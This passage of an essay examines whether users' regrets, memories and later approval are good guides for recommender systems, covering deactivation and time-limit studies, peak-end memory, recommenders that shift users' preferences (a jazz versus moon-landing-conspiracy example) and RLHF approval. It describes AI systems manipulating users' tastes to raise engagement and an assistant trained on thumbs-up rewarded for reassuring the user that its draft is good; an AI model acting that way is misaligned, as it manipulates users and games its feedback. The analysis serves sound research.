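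Unhappiness may also lead people to watch more television. Frey and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out, but find it hard to see why it would happen only among people whose time is valuable. That is a reasonable point, although a self-employed lawyer with too few clients could have flexible hours, watch a lot of television in the evenings and be dissatisfied with life, all for the same reason.

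Their results also suggest a harm that viewers would not recognise in hindsight. Heavy viewers cared more about being rich, trusted other people less and felt less safe walking alone after dark. Controlling for these and two similar differences halved the 0.18-point gap. If television causes such attitudes, a viewer may be worse off without connecting her dissatisfaction with what she watches, so her regret would not reflect that harm.

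### Trying life without the platform

Researchers can supply the missing comparison by paying people to leave a platform for a while. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) randomised 2,897 Facebook users, paying some of them to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Deactivating improved an index of subjective well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. Afterwards, those who had left used Facebook less than the control group did, and would have accepted less money to give it up again.

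These people had recently lived both with and without Facebook, so they were unusually well informed when they changed their price. But they may also have changed it because four weeks had weakened their habit. A former smoker might ask for less money to go without cigarettes, whether or not she thinks smoking was bad for her.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment from the weeks before the 2020 presidential election. Meta invited users through their feeds, and the main analysis covers 19,857 people on Facebook and 15,585 on Instagram. The researchers offered 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest $25 for one week. Because both groups deactivated, the results show the effect of five additional weeks. At the end, participants said how much of the time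 in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

Leaving Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result missed the preregistered significance threshold after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. On average, the effects were roughly equivalent to 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Leaving Instagram had the largest effect on women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 standard deviations, but the researchers had not preregistered that comparison.

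Small effects on mood don't show that the time on these platforms was well spent, because people who left spent much of the freed time on other apps. Phone records from some participants suggest that those who left Instagram spent all of that time on other apps, and those who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of it there. The experiment therefore compares one feed mostly with other feeds and websites, which for the woman with the videos is closer to switching apps than to going to bed.

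The sample may also have affected the results. Everyone in it had agreed to deactivate for $25 a week, and fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study, so those who would miss the platform the most probably stayed out.

### Setting limits for oneself

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested whether people act on such regrets when they get the chance. Their 2020 study included about 2,000 American adults, whose phones recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, more than half said that they had used their phones too much over the previous three weeks, according to the economists' later policy brief, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026). About 40% would ideally have cut their use by more than a fifth, while 42% wanted no change.

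The researchers then gave a random group an app to set daily time limits. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, and in most cases users could not override a limit on the spot. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Nobody paid people to set limits, yet 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept using them to the end. On average, participants would have given up $4.20 to keep the app for three weeks. At least some of the regret was evidently sincere, although the surveys had guided people through choosing limits that matched their stated ideals, which probably increased the effect.

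Separately, the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day while the payments lasted. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the next three weeks and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that, which suggests that using these apps is habit-forming.

Allcott and colleagues combined the two results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than double the effect of the limits alone, because in the model an extra hour today makes people want more tomorrow. The amount varies widely between participants. By the brief's estimates, it is less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

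"Self-control problem" here means using an app for longer than one would have chosen in advance, so the estimate treats the patient self's preferences as the correct ones, as the two-selves models do. Participants' reports of how they felt support this assumption only weakly. Both groups reported less mindless phone use. Subjective well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations with the payments and by a statistically insignificant 0.04 with the limits. Better concentration accounts for much of the improvement, and neither treatment significantly changed happiness or life satisfaction.

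The brief's estimate of the welfare loss is also smaller than "31% of use" might suggest, at about $4.62 per person over three weeks. At 48 minutes of overuse a day, that is roughly 28 cents per hour of overuse. The loss can be this low because the extra time still has some value, and the loss is only the difference between that value and the value of what the person would have preferred to do.

One further result complicates the case for hindsight. Participants in the control group predicted their own use quite well, underestimating it by only 6 minutes a day, or about 4%. If people already know roughly how long they will spend on these apps, hindsight can't teach them much about that. Its main advantage over a decision at 11 pm would then be the absence of temptation, which a decision at breakfast also has. (A person can be right about her average over three weeks and still believe every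 night that tonight she will watch just one video.)

### Wishing that nobody used it

Allcott and colleagues stress that people can overuse something and still benefit from it. They cite estimates that individual platforms are worth from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year to their American users, compared with about $20 billion lost to self-control problems on social media. Economists commonly estimate such values by asking people how much they would have to be paid to leave a platform while everyone else stays.

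Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, argue that this method leaves out the harm a popular product does to people who don't use it. They ran experiments in which American college students stated, with money at stake, what TikTok and Instagram were worth to them. The sample was more than 1,000 students (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026, *Product market traps in social media*). The students gave one value for leaving a platform by themselves and another for having the other students leave it too.

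According to a brief on the working-paper version of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, users would on average have had to be paid $59 to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram if others stayed. But on average they would have paid $28 to have everyone, themselves included, leave TikTok, and $10 to have everyone leave Instagram. By these estimates, 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users would be better off if the platform did not exist.

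Treating the TikTok averages as one student's valuations shows how both wishes fit together:

| Situation | Value to her |
|---|---|
| Nobody uses TikTok | $0 |
| Everybody uses it, including her | −$28 |
| Everybody uses it except her | −$87 |

The user is $59 better off using TikTok than being the only one who doesn't. The usual method records this $59 gain, but she would be better off if TikTok had never existed.

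If the operator showed this student a summary of her month and asked whether she regretted using TikTok, she could truthfully say no. Staying was her best choice given what her friends were doing, so asking about her own conduct wouldn't reveal the problem. The students' valuations measure their preferences, including one about a situation that no user can bring about alone, but not how they would feel on a campus without TikTok. The mood experiments can't show that either, because participants left while most of their friends stayed.

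### What memory leaves out

Most of these studies rely on memory at some point, and memory is a poor record of how an experience felt. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished experienced utility, which is how good or bad an episode feels as it happens, from remembered utility, which is how good or bad a person later judges it to have been. In a 1993 experiment, he and his colleagues had 32 people hold one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed by about one degree but remained unpleasant. When asked which trial they would repeat, 22 people chose the longer one.

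Kahneman explained such choices with the peak-end rule. People remember an episode roughly as the average of its most intense moment and its last, and give little weight to how long it lasted. Suppose a user spends 40 minutes reading an argument online, and a friend reads the same argument and then spends 20 more minutes on milder complaints. Discomfort is scored from 0 to 10 for each ten-minute stretch.

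| | Shorter session | Longer session |
|---|---|---|
| Discomfort in each stretch | 2, 5, 8, 8 | 2, 5, 8, 8, 4, 2 |
| Total discomfort | 23 | 29 |
| Worst stretch | 8 | 8 |
| Last stretch | 8 | 2 |
| Remembered discomfort (average of worst and last) | 8 | 5 |

The friend's longer session contains everything unpleasant in the shorter one and more, but by this rule she will remember it as less bad. A recommender trained on these memories would rank the longer session higher.

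The peak-end rule is only an approximation. Balca Alaybek and colleagues reviewed many studies of it in 2022 and found that the plain average of all the moments predicted people's later ratings about as well as the peak and the end did. Duration made almost no difference to the ratings. For a feed, this neglect of duration may be the more serious error, since users usually complain that sessions go on too long. A user could remember two hours of videos and twenty minutes of them as equally enjoyable.

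The monthly summary that Stray and colleagues propose would partly correct this by stating the hours, but it would not show how much the woman enjoyed them. She can hardly remember how she felt during the sixth clip three weeks ago, so she may weigh the forty hours she can see against pleasure she has mostly forgotten. An operator could occasionally ask users during a session how they feel, and print their answers next to the hours. That would interrupt some evenings, but it would give users better evidence for their later judgement.

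### Respectable regrets and guilt

People may also report regret because they think they ought to feel it. Frey and colleagues cite American data in which people rated television higher in a time-use study than in surveys of general satisfaction. In the time-use study, from 1985, people scored television along with their other activities and gave it 7.8 out of 10, above the average of 7 for all activities. In the satisfaction surveys, people gave it 5.9 in 1975, below an average of 6.8, and 4.8 in 1995. John Robinson and Geoffrey Godbey summed up the attitude as not enjoying television in general but finding last night's programmes "pretty good".

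The lower general ratings may include downsides that viewers don't feel while watching. If so, they are the better guide to welfare. Frey and colleagues mention another explanation, that television has a "couch potato" image and people give the answer they consider socially desirable. The ratings alone can't distinguish between these explanations, and a summary with "40 hours" at the top could also lead people to give the socially desirable answer.

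Hindsight bias can also distort regret. Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how something turned out overestimate how predictable it was. Suppose the woman stays up because her morning meeting is cancelled, and her son wakes at 5 am with a fever. She may tell herself that she should have known better. The late night turned out badly for her, but that doesn't make it a bad decision. A system that treated her regret as a correction would withhold videos the night before her next free morning, even though her son will probably be fine. An operator should therefore look at how often similar evenings end in regret and give little weight to any one of them.

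People's judgements of how they spent their time can reverse as time passes. In a 2006 study, Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan asked students about their winter breaks. Students whose break had just ended tended to regret having worked too little. When people looked back a year, or forty years for some alumni, they more strongly regretted having enjoyed themselves too little. A monthly survey would mostly collect regrets about working too little. Decades later, few people will wish they had watched more clips, but some may wish they had worried less about their free time.

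Guilt can also spoil an otherwise beneficial experience. In 2014, Leonard Reinecke, Tilo Hartmann and Allison Eden published a survey of people's television and game use after work. Exhausted people were more likely to see this use as procrastination and feel guilty about it, and those who felt guilty recovered less. The survey can't prove that guilt caused the poorer recovery. If it did, the people who most needed the rest benefited least from it, and an app that reminded them of their wasted hours would make this worse.

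### Whether memories matter in themselves

A defender of hindsight can answer that remembered utility matters in its own right, because people live with their memories for years and use them to decide what to do next. Donald Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Kahneman ran a trial with 682 patients having a colonoscopy. For a random half, the doctor left the instrument in place for up to three extra minutes at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. These patients remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant and were somewhat more likely to return for another in later years, which may have improved their medical care.

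Memories can matter even when they don't affect later choices. Kahneman used to ask people what holiday they would choose if they knew they would lose their photographs and all memory of it afterwards. Many would choose a different one, so part of what they want from a holiday is to remember it. The philosopher David Velleman argues that later events can also change what earlier ones contribute to a life. For example, years of practice contribute something different to the life of a violinist who later joins an orchestra than to the life of one who gives up, even if every hour felt the same.

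This is a good reason to count memories, but not to count only memories. A patient who forgets an hour of agony has still suffered it. The argument also applies to some recommendations more than others. A very good film may give the woman something to think about and discuss with her sister for years, and a rating taken at midnight would miss most of that. She will have forgotten nearly all of the fourteen clips by the following week. If only memory counts, they were worth almost nothing, however much she laughed, whereas a hedonist would count the laughter in full.

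### Regret as a number to minimise

*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* uses "regret" for something that needs neither memory nor feeling. It defines the regret of a recommendation as a shortfall:

regret = value of the best available option − value of the recommended option

The value of an outing is what the traveller gets from it minus the cost of the journey. The recommender estimates the expected regret for each possible suggestion and offers only those for which it is below a set limit. If there are none, it makes no suggestion and the traveller decides for herself.

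The formula measures regret by comparing the chosen option with the best one available, so the result can differ from what a person feels. A traveller whom the system sends to a decent restaurant has regret under the formula if there was a better one nearby, even if she enjoys the meal and never learns of the alternative. Another traveller who made the best choice available has none, even if she later wishes she had stayed at home. This definition avoids most of the problems with guilt, bias and memory, but only because the designer has already decided what each outing is worth to each person, which is what asking people about their regrets was supposed to reveal.

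The paper tests the idea on 250 simulated travellers over 60 days. With an ordinary recommender, 36.7% of leisure trips had negative net value for the traveller. With the regret ceiling, 22.8% did, and the average value of a trip rose from 0.089 to 0.242. A loose ceiling that excluded only the worst suggestions worked best. Tighter ceilings lowered the average value because the system withheld so many suggestions that travellers fell back on their own choices.

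Part of the reason may be that the formula compares a suggestion with the best available option. Suppose the best café in town is worth 10 to a traveller, the system can suggest one worth 7, and she would find one worth 3 on her own. The suggestion would make her 4 points better off, but its regret is 3, so a system with a regret limit of 2 would withhold it and leave her with the worst of the three. The paper introduces regret as a comparison with what the user would have chosen independently, and the suggestion would pass by that standard. For a video app, the better comparison is also with what the woman would probably have done otherwise, not with the best evening anyone could have arranged for her.

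### When regret is evidence and when it is part of the loss

Regret is most informative when a person has learned something specific, for example that she can't concentrate on a Friday after five hours' sleep. It is more convincing if she feels it after several similar evenings, if she still feels it when reminded how much she enjoyed them, and if she acts on it when doing so is easy. The people who set limits on their phones and kept them for twelve weeks gave better evidence than a survey answer would, because they had to give something up. Acting on a regret doesn't prove that it is correct, since guilt can also make people set limits. The regret is correct if they are then better rested, happier, or better off by whatever other measure of welfare one accepts.

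In other cases, most of the harm may come from the regret itself. Under the milder assumption about tiredness, the woman in the earlier example was 1 point better off than if she had gone to bed early. If she then spends Friday ashamed of herself, and the shame takes away 3 points, she ends up 2 points worse off. Her regret is then accurate, but only because the regret itself made her worse off. A recommender that learned from her verdict would stop offering the videos and bring her back to 0, whereas she would have been at 1 if she had watched them and felt no shame.

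A hedonist would try to relieve the shame. Someone who thinks that a person's ideals are part of her good might say that the shame correctly registers a failure to live as she wants to, and that an app which soothed it would help her ignore something she cares about. The operator can't settle that disagreement with data, but it can test whether its own summary is doing harm by showing it to a random half of its users and comparing the two groups' sleep, viewing and mood over the following weeks. If those who saw it felt worse but watched just as much and went to bed no earlier, the summary would be doing harm.

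## When the recommender changes what the user wants

A user who regrets an evening on an app has much the same tastes as when she opened it. After a year of daily recommendations, her tastes may have changed, and the recommender may have helped to change them. A system that learns from her later approval can gain it by recommending things she already wants, or by changing her tastes until she approves of its recommendations.

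### One set of scores, two stories

Suppose that in January the operator of the video app can choose between two policies for the coming year. Under "Keep", the app goes on showing the woman the comedy and cooking videos she already likes. Under "Shift", it shows her more and more videos of a kind she would now rather skip, until she comes to like them. The table gives each policy's score out of 10.

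| | Keep | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| By her preferences in January | 6 | 2 |
| By the preferences that each policy produces | 6 | 9 |

In January, she would pick "keep". If she spends the year on "shift", she will be glad of it in December, and an operator that relies on her judgment then will conclude that "shift" was better, by 9 to 6.

A recommender's new videos might lead a user to love jazz. It sounds like noise to her at first, but after a few months she can follow what the players are doing, and she starts going to concerts with her sister. The new videos might instead claim that NASA faked the moon landings. She finds them silly at first, but after a few months she spends every evening in an online group of believers and feels sorry for anyone who trusts the official account.

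Both versions can have the same scores. She is sincere in both January and December, and she has no regrets to report in a survey. She may also remember the whole year accurately, so her approval needn't depend on a faulty memory. Most people would call the first change education and the second manipulation, but an operator that has only the scores can't tell them apart.

A recommender can change what its users want even if its operator doesn't intend it to. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) explained that a recommender trained to maximise engagement over a long period has an incentive to make its users easier to satisfy. Some tastes may be easier to satisfy because the recommender has more material for them, and a user with one strong taste may engage more than a user with several mild ones. They added that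 nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice.

### Choosing for a person who will change

In a 1953 paper on the welfare economics of variable tastes, Harsanyi considered a person whose tastes change along with her situation, so that she may be better off by one set of tastes but not by the other. His later principle, that only a person's present informed preferences count, gives an answer at any one moment, but that answer changes with her tastes, from "keep" in January to "shift" in December.

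Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) describes adaptive preferences, in which a person stops wanting what she can't have without noticing that this is why. The fox in the fable, for example, can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster contrasted this with learning and with deliberately training oneself to want something. One sign that a preference is adaptive rather than learned is that it tends to reverse when the old circumstances return.

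An operator could try this by putting the woman back on her January feed for two months. If she no longer missed jazz, her taste for it had probably depended on the app recommending it. But her belief about the moon landings might last through the two months as well as a real love of jazz would, because by then she has friends who share it. The test can reveal some shallow preferences, but a preference that passes it may still result from manipulation.

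L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about experiences that a person can't properly imagine beforehand and that change what she cares about. Her best-known example is becoming a parent. Someone without children can't tell from her present preferences whether she would like being a parent, because she would judge that life by different ones. Paul suggests that she could choose based on whether she wants to discover who she would become. Wanting to discover this is also a good reason to spend a few months listening to jazz. But someone using a video feed never faces such a choice, because her preferences change gradually, one video at a time.

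Krister Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) discusses a person who will prefer being single if she marries and will prefer being married if she stays single. He argues that what is prudent for her depends on how much she would favour each life if she led it, not on how she would feel about a life she never leads. If we simply apply this view to the scores at the end of the year, "shift" is the prudent choice in both stories.

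Richard Pettigrew gives the earlier self a say. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he proposes that a person value each possible future by a weighted average of how her past, present and future selves in that future would value it. He allows her a good deal of freedom in setting the weights. If her January self has weight w and her December self has the rest, the sums are:

keep = 6

shift = 2w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 7w

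"Shift" wins if w is below 3/7, or about 43%. The same threshold applies to jazz and to the moon landings, unless she gives less weight to a future self she would be ashamed of. She might well do so, but she would then be using her January values to decide how much her December values count.

The average also assumes that she used the rating scale the same way when she gave a 2 in January and a 9 in December. She may have given the 9 because the year was better for her or because she had become easier to please. Elster's fox, who stops wanting the grapes he can't reach, shows how the second could happen.

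Other theories of welfare don't need to choose between her selves. A hedonist would add up how she felt over the year, and would favour "shift" in both stories if the group of believers made her happy. Someone who counts knowledge as part of a good life can say that she is worse off in one respect in the conspiracy story, however happy she is. An operator that followed this view would also have to decide what is true.

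### Staying close to "natural" preferences

In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues try to avoid deciding which changes are good. They identify some changes that they consider reasonably safe and penalise a recommender for producing others. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose, use it to predict how a new recommender would alter users' preferences, and then score that recommender by a sum of this form:

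score = engagement by current preferences + a × engagement by initial preferences + b × engagement by natural preferences

"Natural" preferences are those the user would have developed if the recommender had picked items at random. The researchers would rather have used as the baseline a person who could see everything on offer and fully controlled how her tastes developed, but no such person exists to supply the data.

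Their experiments give the three terms equal weight. If a random feed would have left the woman's tastes alone, "keep" scores 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 and "shift" scores 9 + 2 + 2 = 13, so the method selects "keep". If a random feed would instead have changed her in the same way as "shift", and her changed preferences would give "keep" a 3, then "keep" scores 6 + 6 + 3 = 15 and "shift" scores 9 + 2 + 9 = 20, so the method selects "shift".

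So the result depends on whether she would have changed anyway, not on whether the change involved jazz or the moon landings. A random feed isn't neutral either, because it reflects whatever people upload most. If a third of the catalogue claimed that NASA faked the landings, coming to believe this might count as a natural change.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users designed to become more predictable if they developed certain tastes. A recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed users towards those tastes. It scored 7.49 by users' current preferences but −0.08 by their initial ones. A recommender that looked only one step ahead scored 5.71 by current preferences and 1.99 by initial ones. Adding the penalties raised the long-term recommender's score by initial preferences to 6.21 and lowered its score by current preferences to 5.28. Engagement therefore fell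 by about 30%, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight.

That comparison used the simulated users' true preferences, which a real operator would have to estimate. When the researchers used their predictive model to train and evaluate recommenders instead, the penalised one still scored higher, but the unpenalised one's estimated total was 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. An operator relying on such estimates could seriously underestimate the harm.

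### Eight ways to judge the same year

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) sets out the alternatives more generally. The standard model of an AI system that plans ahead has a set of situations, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads to each new situation, and one fixed reward function to maximise. The paper adds a variable, θ, for the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and mood. Each value of θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ.

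If one policy is best according to every set of preferences θ the person could reach, the system should presumably follow it. If no such policy exists, the setting is called "normatively ambiguous". The choice between "keep" and "shift" is ambiguous because her January preferences favour "keep" by 6 to 2 and her changed preferences favour "shift" by 9 to 3.

In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He values the first exposure at −100, but it converts him, and he then values each further one at +100. Over three or more steps, a system that maximizes the sum of his reactions as they occur will always convert him. They point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable, and conclude that the structure alone may not be enough to determine the right objective.

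The paper compares eight objectives. To apply them here, suppose the scores are points per month, the woman's preferences change after three months of "shift", and the system plans for a full year. "Keep" is also the policy that leaves her preferences alone.

| Objective | How it judges the year | Choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each month by her preferences in that month | Shift, 87 to 72 | Rewards making her easier to please |
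| Final reward | The whole year by her December preferences | Shift, 108 to 72 | Ignores her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The whole year by her January preferences | Keep, 72 to 24 | Locks in whatever she started with |
| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences she would have had without the system | Keep, unless she would have changed anyway | Gives up on improving her natural course |
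| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but without altering how her preferences develop | Keep | May allow almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The next step only | Keep, 6 to 2 | Misses delayed harm |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that somebody has declared correct | Either | Somebody has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | Allows only policies that none of her possible selves ranks below doing nothing | Keep | May allow only doing nothing |

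Real-time reward is the closest match to recommenders that maximise engagement over a long period, since each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. In the example, a system maximising real-time reward chooses "shift" only if it plans more than seven months ahead. "Shift" earns 2 points a month for three months and 9 a month after that, so it catches up with "keep" at seven months, when both have 42. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a person who has two possible sets of preferences and cannot return to the first after moving to the second. If she will be more satisfied on average after the change than she could be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will change her.

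Shortening a recommender's horizon prevents some of its influence on users but creates other problems, such as more clickbait. Clickbait gets more clicks now but disappoints users later, so a recommender that optimizes only for the next click will favor it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

The effect of using initial reward depends on when the operator installs the system, so it may be less respectful of the user than it sounds. If the system is installed after the woman has joined the group of believers, it will favour keeping her there, and may even push her back towards the group if she begins to have doubts. Using initial reward can also harm a person by holding them to an early wish. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial preferences will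 steer him into poetry and keep him at it.

Carroll and colleagues' ParetoUD ("UD" stands for "unambiguous desirability") is the most cautious. It rules out "shift" because "shift" scores below "keep" by her January preferences. It would allow a smaller step, such as adding one jazz video a week to her usual feed, if the new feed still scored 6 by her January preferences and scored 4 instead of 3 by her later ones. But it would also allow adding one moon-landing video a week if the scores were the same.

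Only privileged reward deliberately treats the two stories differently, because someone has decided in advance that jazz lovers judge well and conspiracy theorists don't. Carroll and colleagues conclude that every objective either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They remain cautiously hopeful because people help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of how. For example, friends introduce each other to jazz without calculating scores, though they usually know much more about each other than a score out of 10 would tell them.

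### Asking people how they want to change

A friend might know how the woman would like to change. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't explicitly represent such wishes, or meta-preferences. Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that no solution will work without knowing them. They object to penalising every departure from a random feed, because users welcome some of the changes a recommender causes.

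The relevant higher-order preferences are about which tastes to have in future. One of the two researchers, for example, dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them. Asking the woman about such preferences could distinguish the two stories, which the scores could not do. In January, she might say that she wishes she enjoyed jazz as her sister does, and that she would hate to become someone who thinks NASA faked the moon landings.

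People also care how their preferences change. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) call these concerns "preference-change preferences" in *Recognising the importance of preference change*. The woman may be happy to acquire a taste for jazz by listening to it and reading about it, but not by having the app quietly play it whenever it detects that she is in a good mood. Franklin and colleagues cite Ben Colburn's argument that unconscious influence of this kind interferes with autonomy, because a person who is unaware of it can't correctly understand why she has the resulting preference.

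Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender predict how an item would change a user and ask for her consent before showing it. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content before they watch.

Users can consent to a film more easily than to a new outlook. The operator would have to predict the change well and then describe it, and the user's answer could depend on the description. "Would you like to learn to question official accounts?" and "Would you like to join a group that believes NASA faked the moon landings?" might lead to the same videos. Paul's difficulty also applies here, because the woman can't fully know what she is agreeing to.

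The recommender could also change her wishes about her own preferences. After a year in the group, she may wish she had joined sooner. Ashton and Franklin admit that a system could alter these wishes and then change her preferences with her apparent approval. They expect such wishes to be more stable than ordinary preferences, but say it is an open question how easily a system could change them.

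The operator could protect against this by continuing to rely on her January answers, but that would also lock in the outlook she had in January. For example, someone raised to despise a group of people may want never to feel warmth towards them, and losing that wish could be very good for her. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak higher-order preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one. If she thinks she ought to like jazz but still finds it unbearable, the operator should probably keep recommending the comedy she enjoys.

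### Conditions on a favourable final verdict

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, combine a verdict after the event with limits on how the system may bring it about. They regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, and want to govern it. Their system would maximise an estimate of the person's well-being over the whole period, subject to five conditions. The one they call reflective endorsement is:

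dissatisfaction with the period, judged by the person's final preferences ≤ a set tolerance

Dissatisfaction is high if she would, looking back, prefer some readily available alternative. After "keep", she prefers "keep" by 6 to 2. After "shift", she prefers "shift" by 9 to 3. She has no complaint in either case, so both policies pass, whether the new videos are about jazz or the moon landings. (The formula requires a judgement at the end but no careful thought, so retrospective endorsement would be a better name for it.)

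The result also depends on the date of the judgement. If she leaves the group of believers after two years and regrets having joined, the policy will pass a judgement made in December of the first year but fail a later one. Kanwal and Tran use one fixed date for simplicity and mention averaging over a longer period as an alternative.

A thorough conversion easily passes this condition, so the other four have to rule out bad ways of converting someone. Of these, epistemic integrity best distinguishes the two stories. It requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences not be expected to grow. She can learn to love jazz without believing anything false, but her enthusiasm for the group depends on a false belief about NASA. Kanwal and Tran limit the condition to factual errors, leaving out moral disagreements, and urge caution where the evidence is weak. The condition would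 still allow a feed to give her a taste for gossip or outrage by showing her only true stories.

Bounded influence might stop that by limiting how far her preferences move from where a comparison policy would have left them. In education, the comparison might be with a human tutor instead of no influence. One version limits the sum of the monthly distances between her preferences and where they would have been under the comparison policy. Suppose she would have stayed at 0 on some scale under that policy, but "shift" moves her 3 points a month to 9, where she stays. The distances over a year are 3, 6 and then 9 for ten months, which add up to 99. If she took the whole year to reach 9 at a steady pace, the total would be 58.5.

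This penalises a change for lasting, so even a small and welcome one will exceed any fixed limit over a long enough period. Kanwal and Tran add a monthly limit meant to control how fast the user changes, but their formula only restricts how far she may be from the comparison in any month, so with a limit of 9 she could move the whole distance overnight.

Inner coherence requires that the system not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, commitments and broader values. If her evenings with the group of believers kept her from the sister she cares about, that would count against the group. But a complete convert may stop seeing her sister and feel no conflict, so this condition works best while the change is incomplete.

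The remaining condition, empowerment under uncertainty, requires the system to keep a person's options open when it isn't sure what she wants. Joining a group that teaches her to distrust outsiders makes it harder for her to change her mind again, while coming to love jazz usually doesn't. This condition may be the best protection against errors that nobody has recognised yet. But it would also count against some commitments that people are right to make, since a child who practises the violin for four hours a day gives up a lot of other things.

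Together, the conditions match the ordinary distinction between education and manipulation more closely than any single score does, but they aren't yet a working method. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure coherence, dissatisfaction and factual error, where to set the limits, and which comparison to use. They also note that comparing a person with how she would have developed anyway is a poor standard if she was already heading towards addiction or violence. Their target, the person's true well-being, includes both objective goods and the satisfaction of her preferences, and they don't say how to weigh the two.

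### Which changes are her own

A person might care less about how much her preferences have changed than about whether the new ones are really hers. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2025) gives a two-part account of authenticity. A person's desires should agree with the desires she reflectively endorses, and she should know what those desires are and understand herself well enough to form good ones. Brown presents this as a minimal account of authenticity and not as a test of changed preferences, but it suggests such a test.

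A desire can be a user's own even if a recommender prompted it. People partly create themselves, and they learn who they are from friends and relatives as well as from looking inward. Brown cites Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and bisexual characters. The recommendations led her to question her sexuality, but she reached the answer herself. A policy that preserved her existing viewing habits might never have prompted the question.

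By December the woman wholeheartedly endorses what she wants in either story, so agreement between her desires doesn't distinguish jazz from the moon landings, but self-understanding may. If she knows that the app introduced her to jazz and that she now likes it for the music, she understands her own taste fairly well. In the moon-landing story, she may believe that she found the evidence about NASA through her own research, when the app selected nearly all of it.

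People who misunderstand why they are shown certain posts can draw false conclusions about themselves, as in Brown's hypothetical case of Farah. Farah thinks of herself as a progressive Muslim, but her feed keeps showing her posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like one, and sees less of her conservative relatives to correct it. But the system may have chosen the posts because of where she lives, so she may have changed her life to correct a trait she never had.

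Brown wants recommenders to show what "users like you" refers to, and to give people more control without removing every surprise. A system could show a user that she often watches videos popular with a certain group and let her choose whether to see more. He acknowledges that even specialists find the most complex recommenders hard to explain.

The operator's explanation to the woman in December could include the record of her year, showing that she skipped the first nine of the new videos, that the app kept recommending more, and that they now make up most of her feed. If the videos are about jazz, she will probably laugh and go on listening. If they claim the moon landings were faked, the record may make her wonder why she trusted them, which is a good reason to show it. But she may also reply that she was lucky the app kept recommending them. Her preference would then pass Brown's test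 as well as the jazz lover's does, and the remaining objection would be that the videos' claim is false.

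## Chat assistants and feedback given after the outcome

While a video app recommends what to watch, a chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude often recommends what to do, for example which television to buy or what to write to a sister after a quarrel. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), Luettgau and colleagues found that after talking to an assistant for 20 minutes, people reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. Users usually rate the advice during the conversation, before they know how it will turn out.

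### Approval as a forecast

Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text, then on examples of good answers. Next, the model writes answers to many prompts, and developers score the answers and adjust the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. Much of the scoring depends on human approval. Users or paid raters say which of two answers they prefer, or press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Developers often train a second model, called a preference model, to predict these judgements for answers that nobody has rated. Training a model on human judgements in this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers now combine it with other signals, such as whether an answer is correct.

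A thumbs-up is a stated preference, and how much the developer can learn from it depends on the request. If the woman with the videos asks for a limerick, she can judge it as soon as she reads it. But she might instead ask the assistant one night to draft a message to her sister after a quarrel. If she gives the draft a thumbs-up then, her rating depends on how she expects her sister to take it, and she won't find out whether she was right until the next day.

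The assistant can also influence that expectation. Training on her thumbs-up can reward it for drafting a better message, but also for telling her that the draft is honest and kind and that her sister will respect her for it.

### An update that users liked

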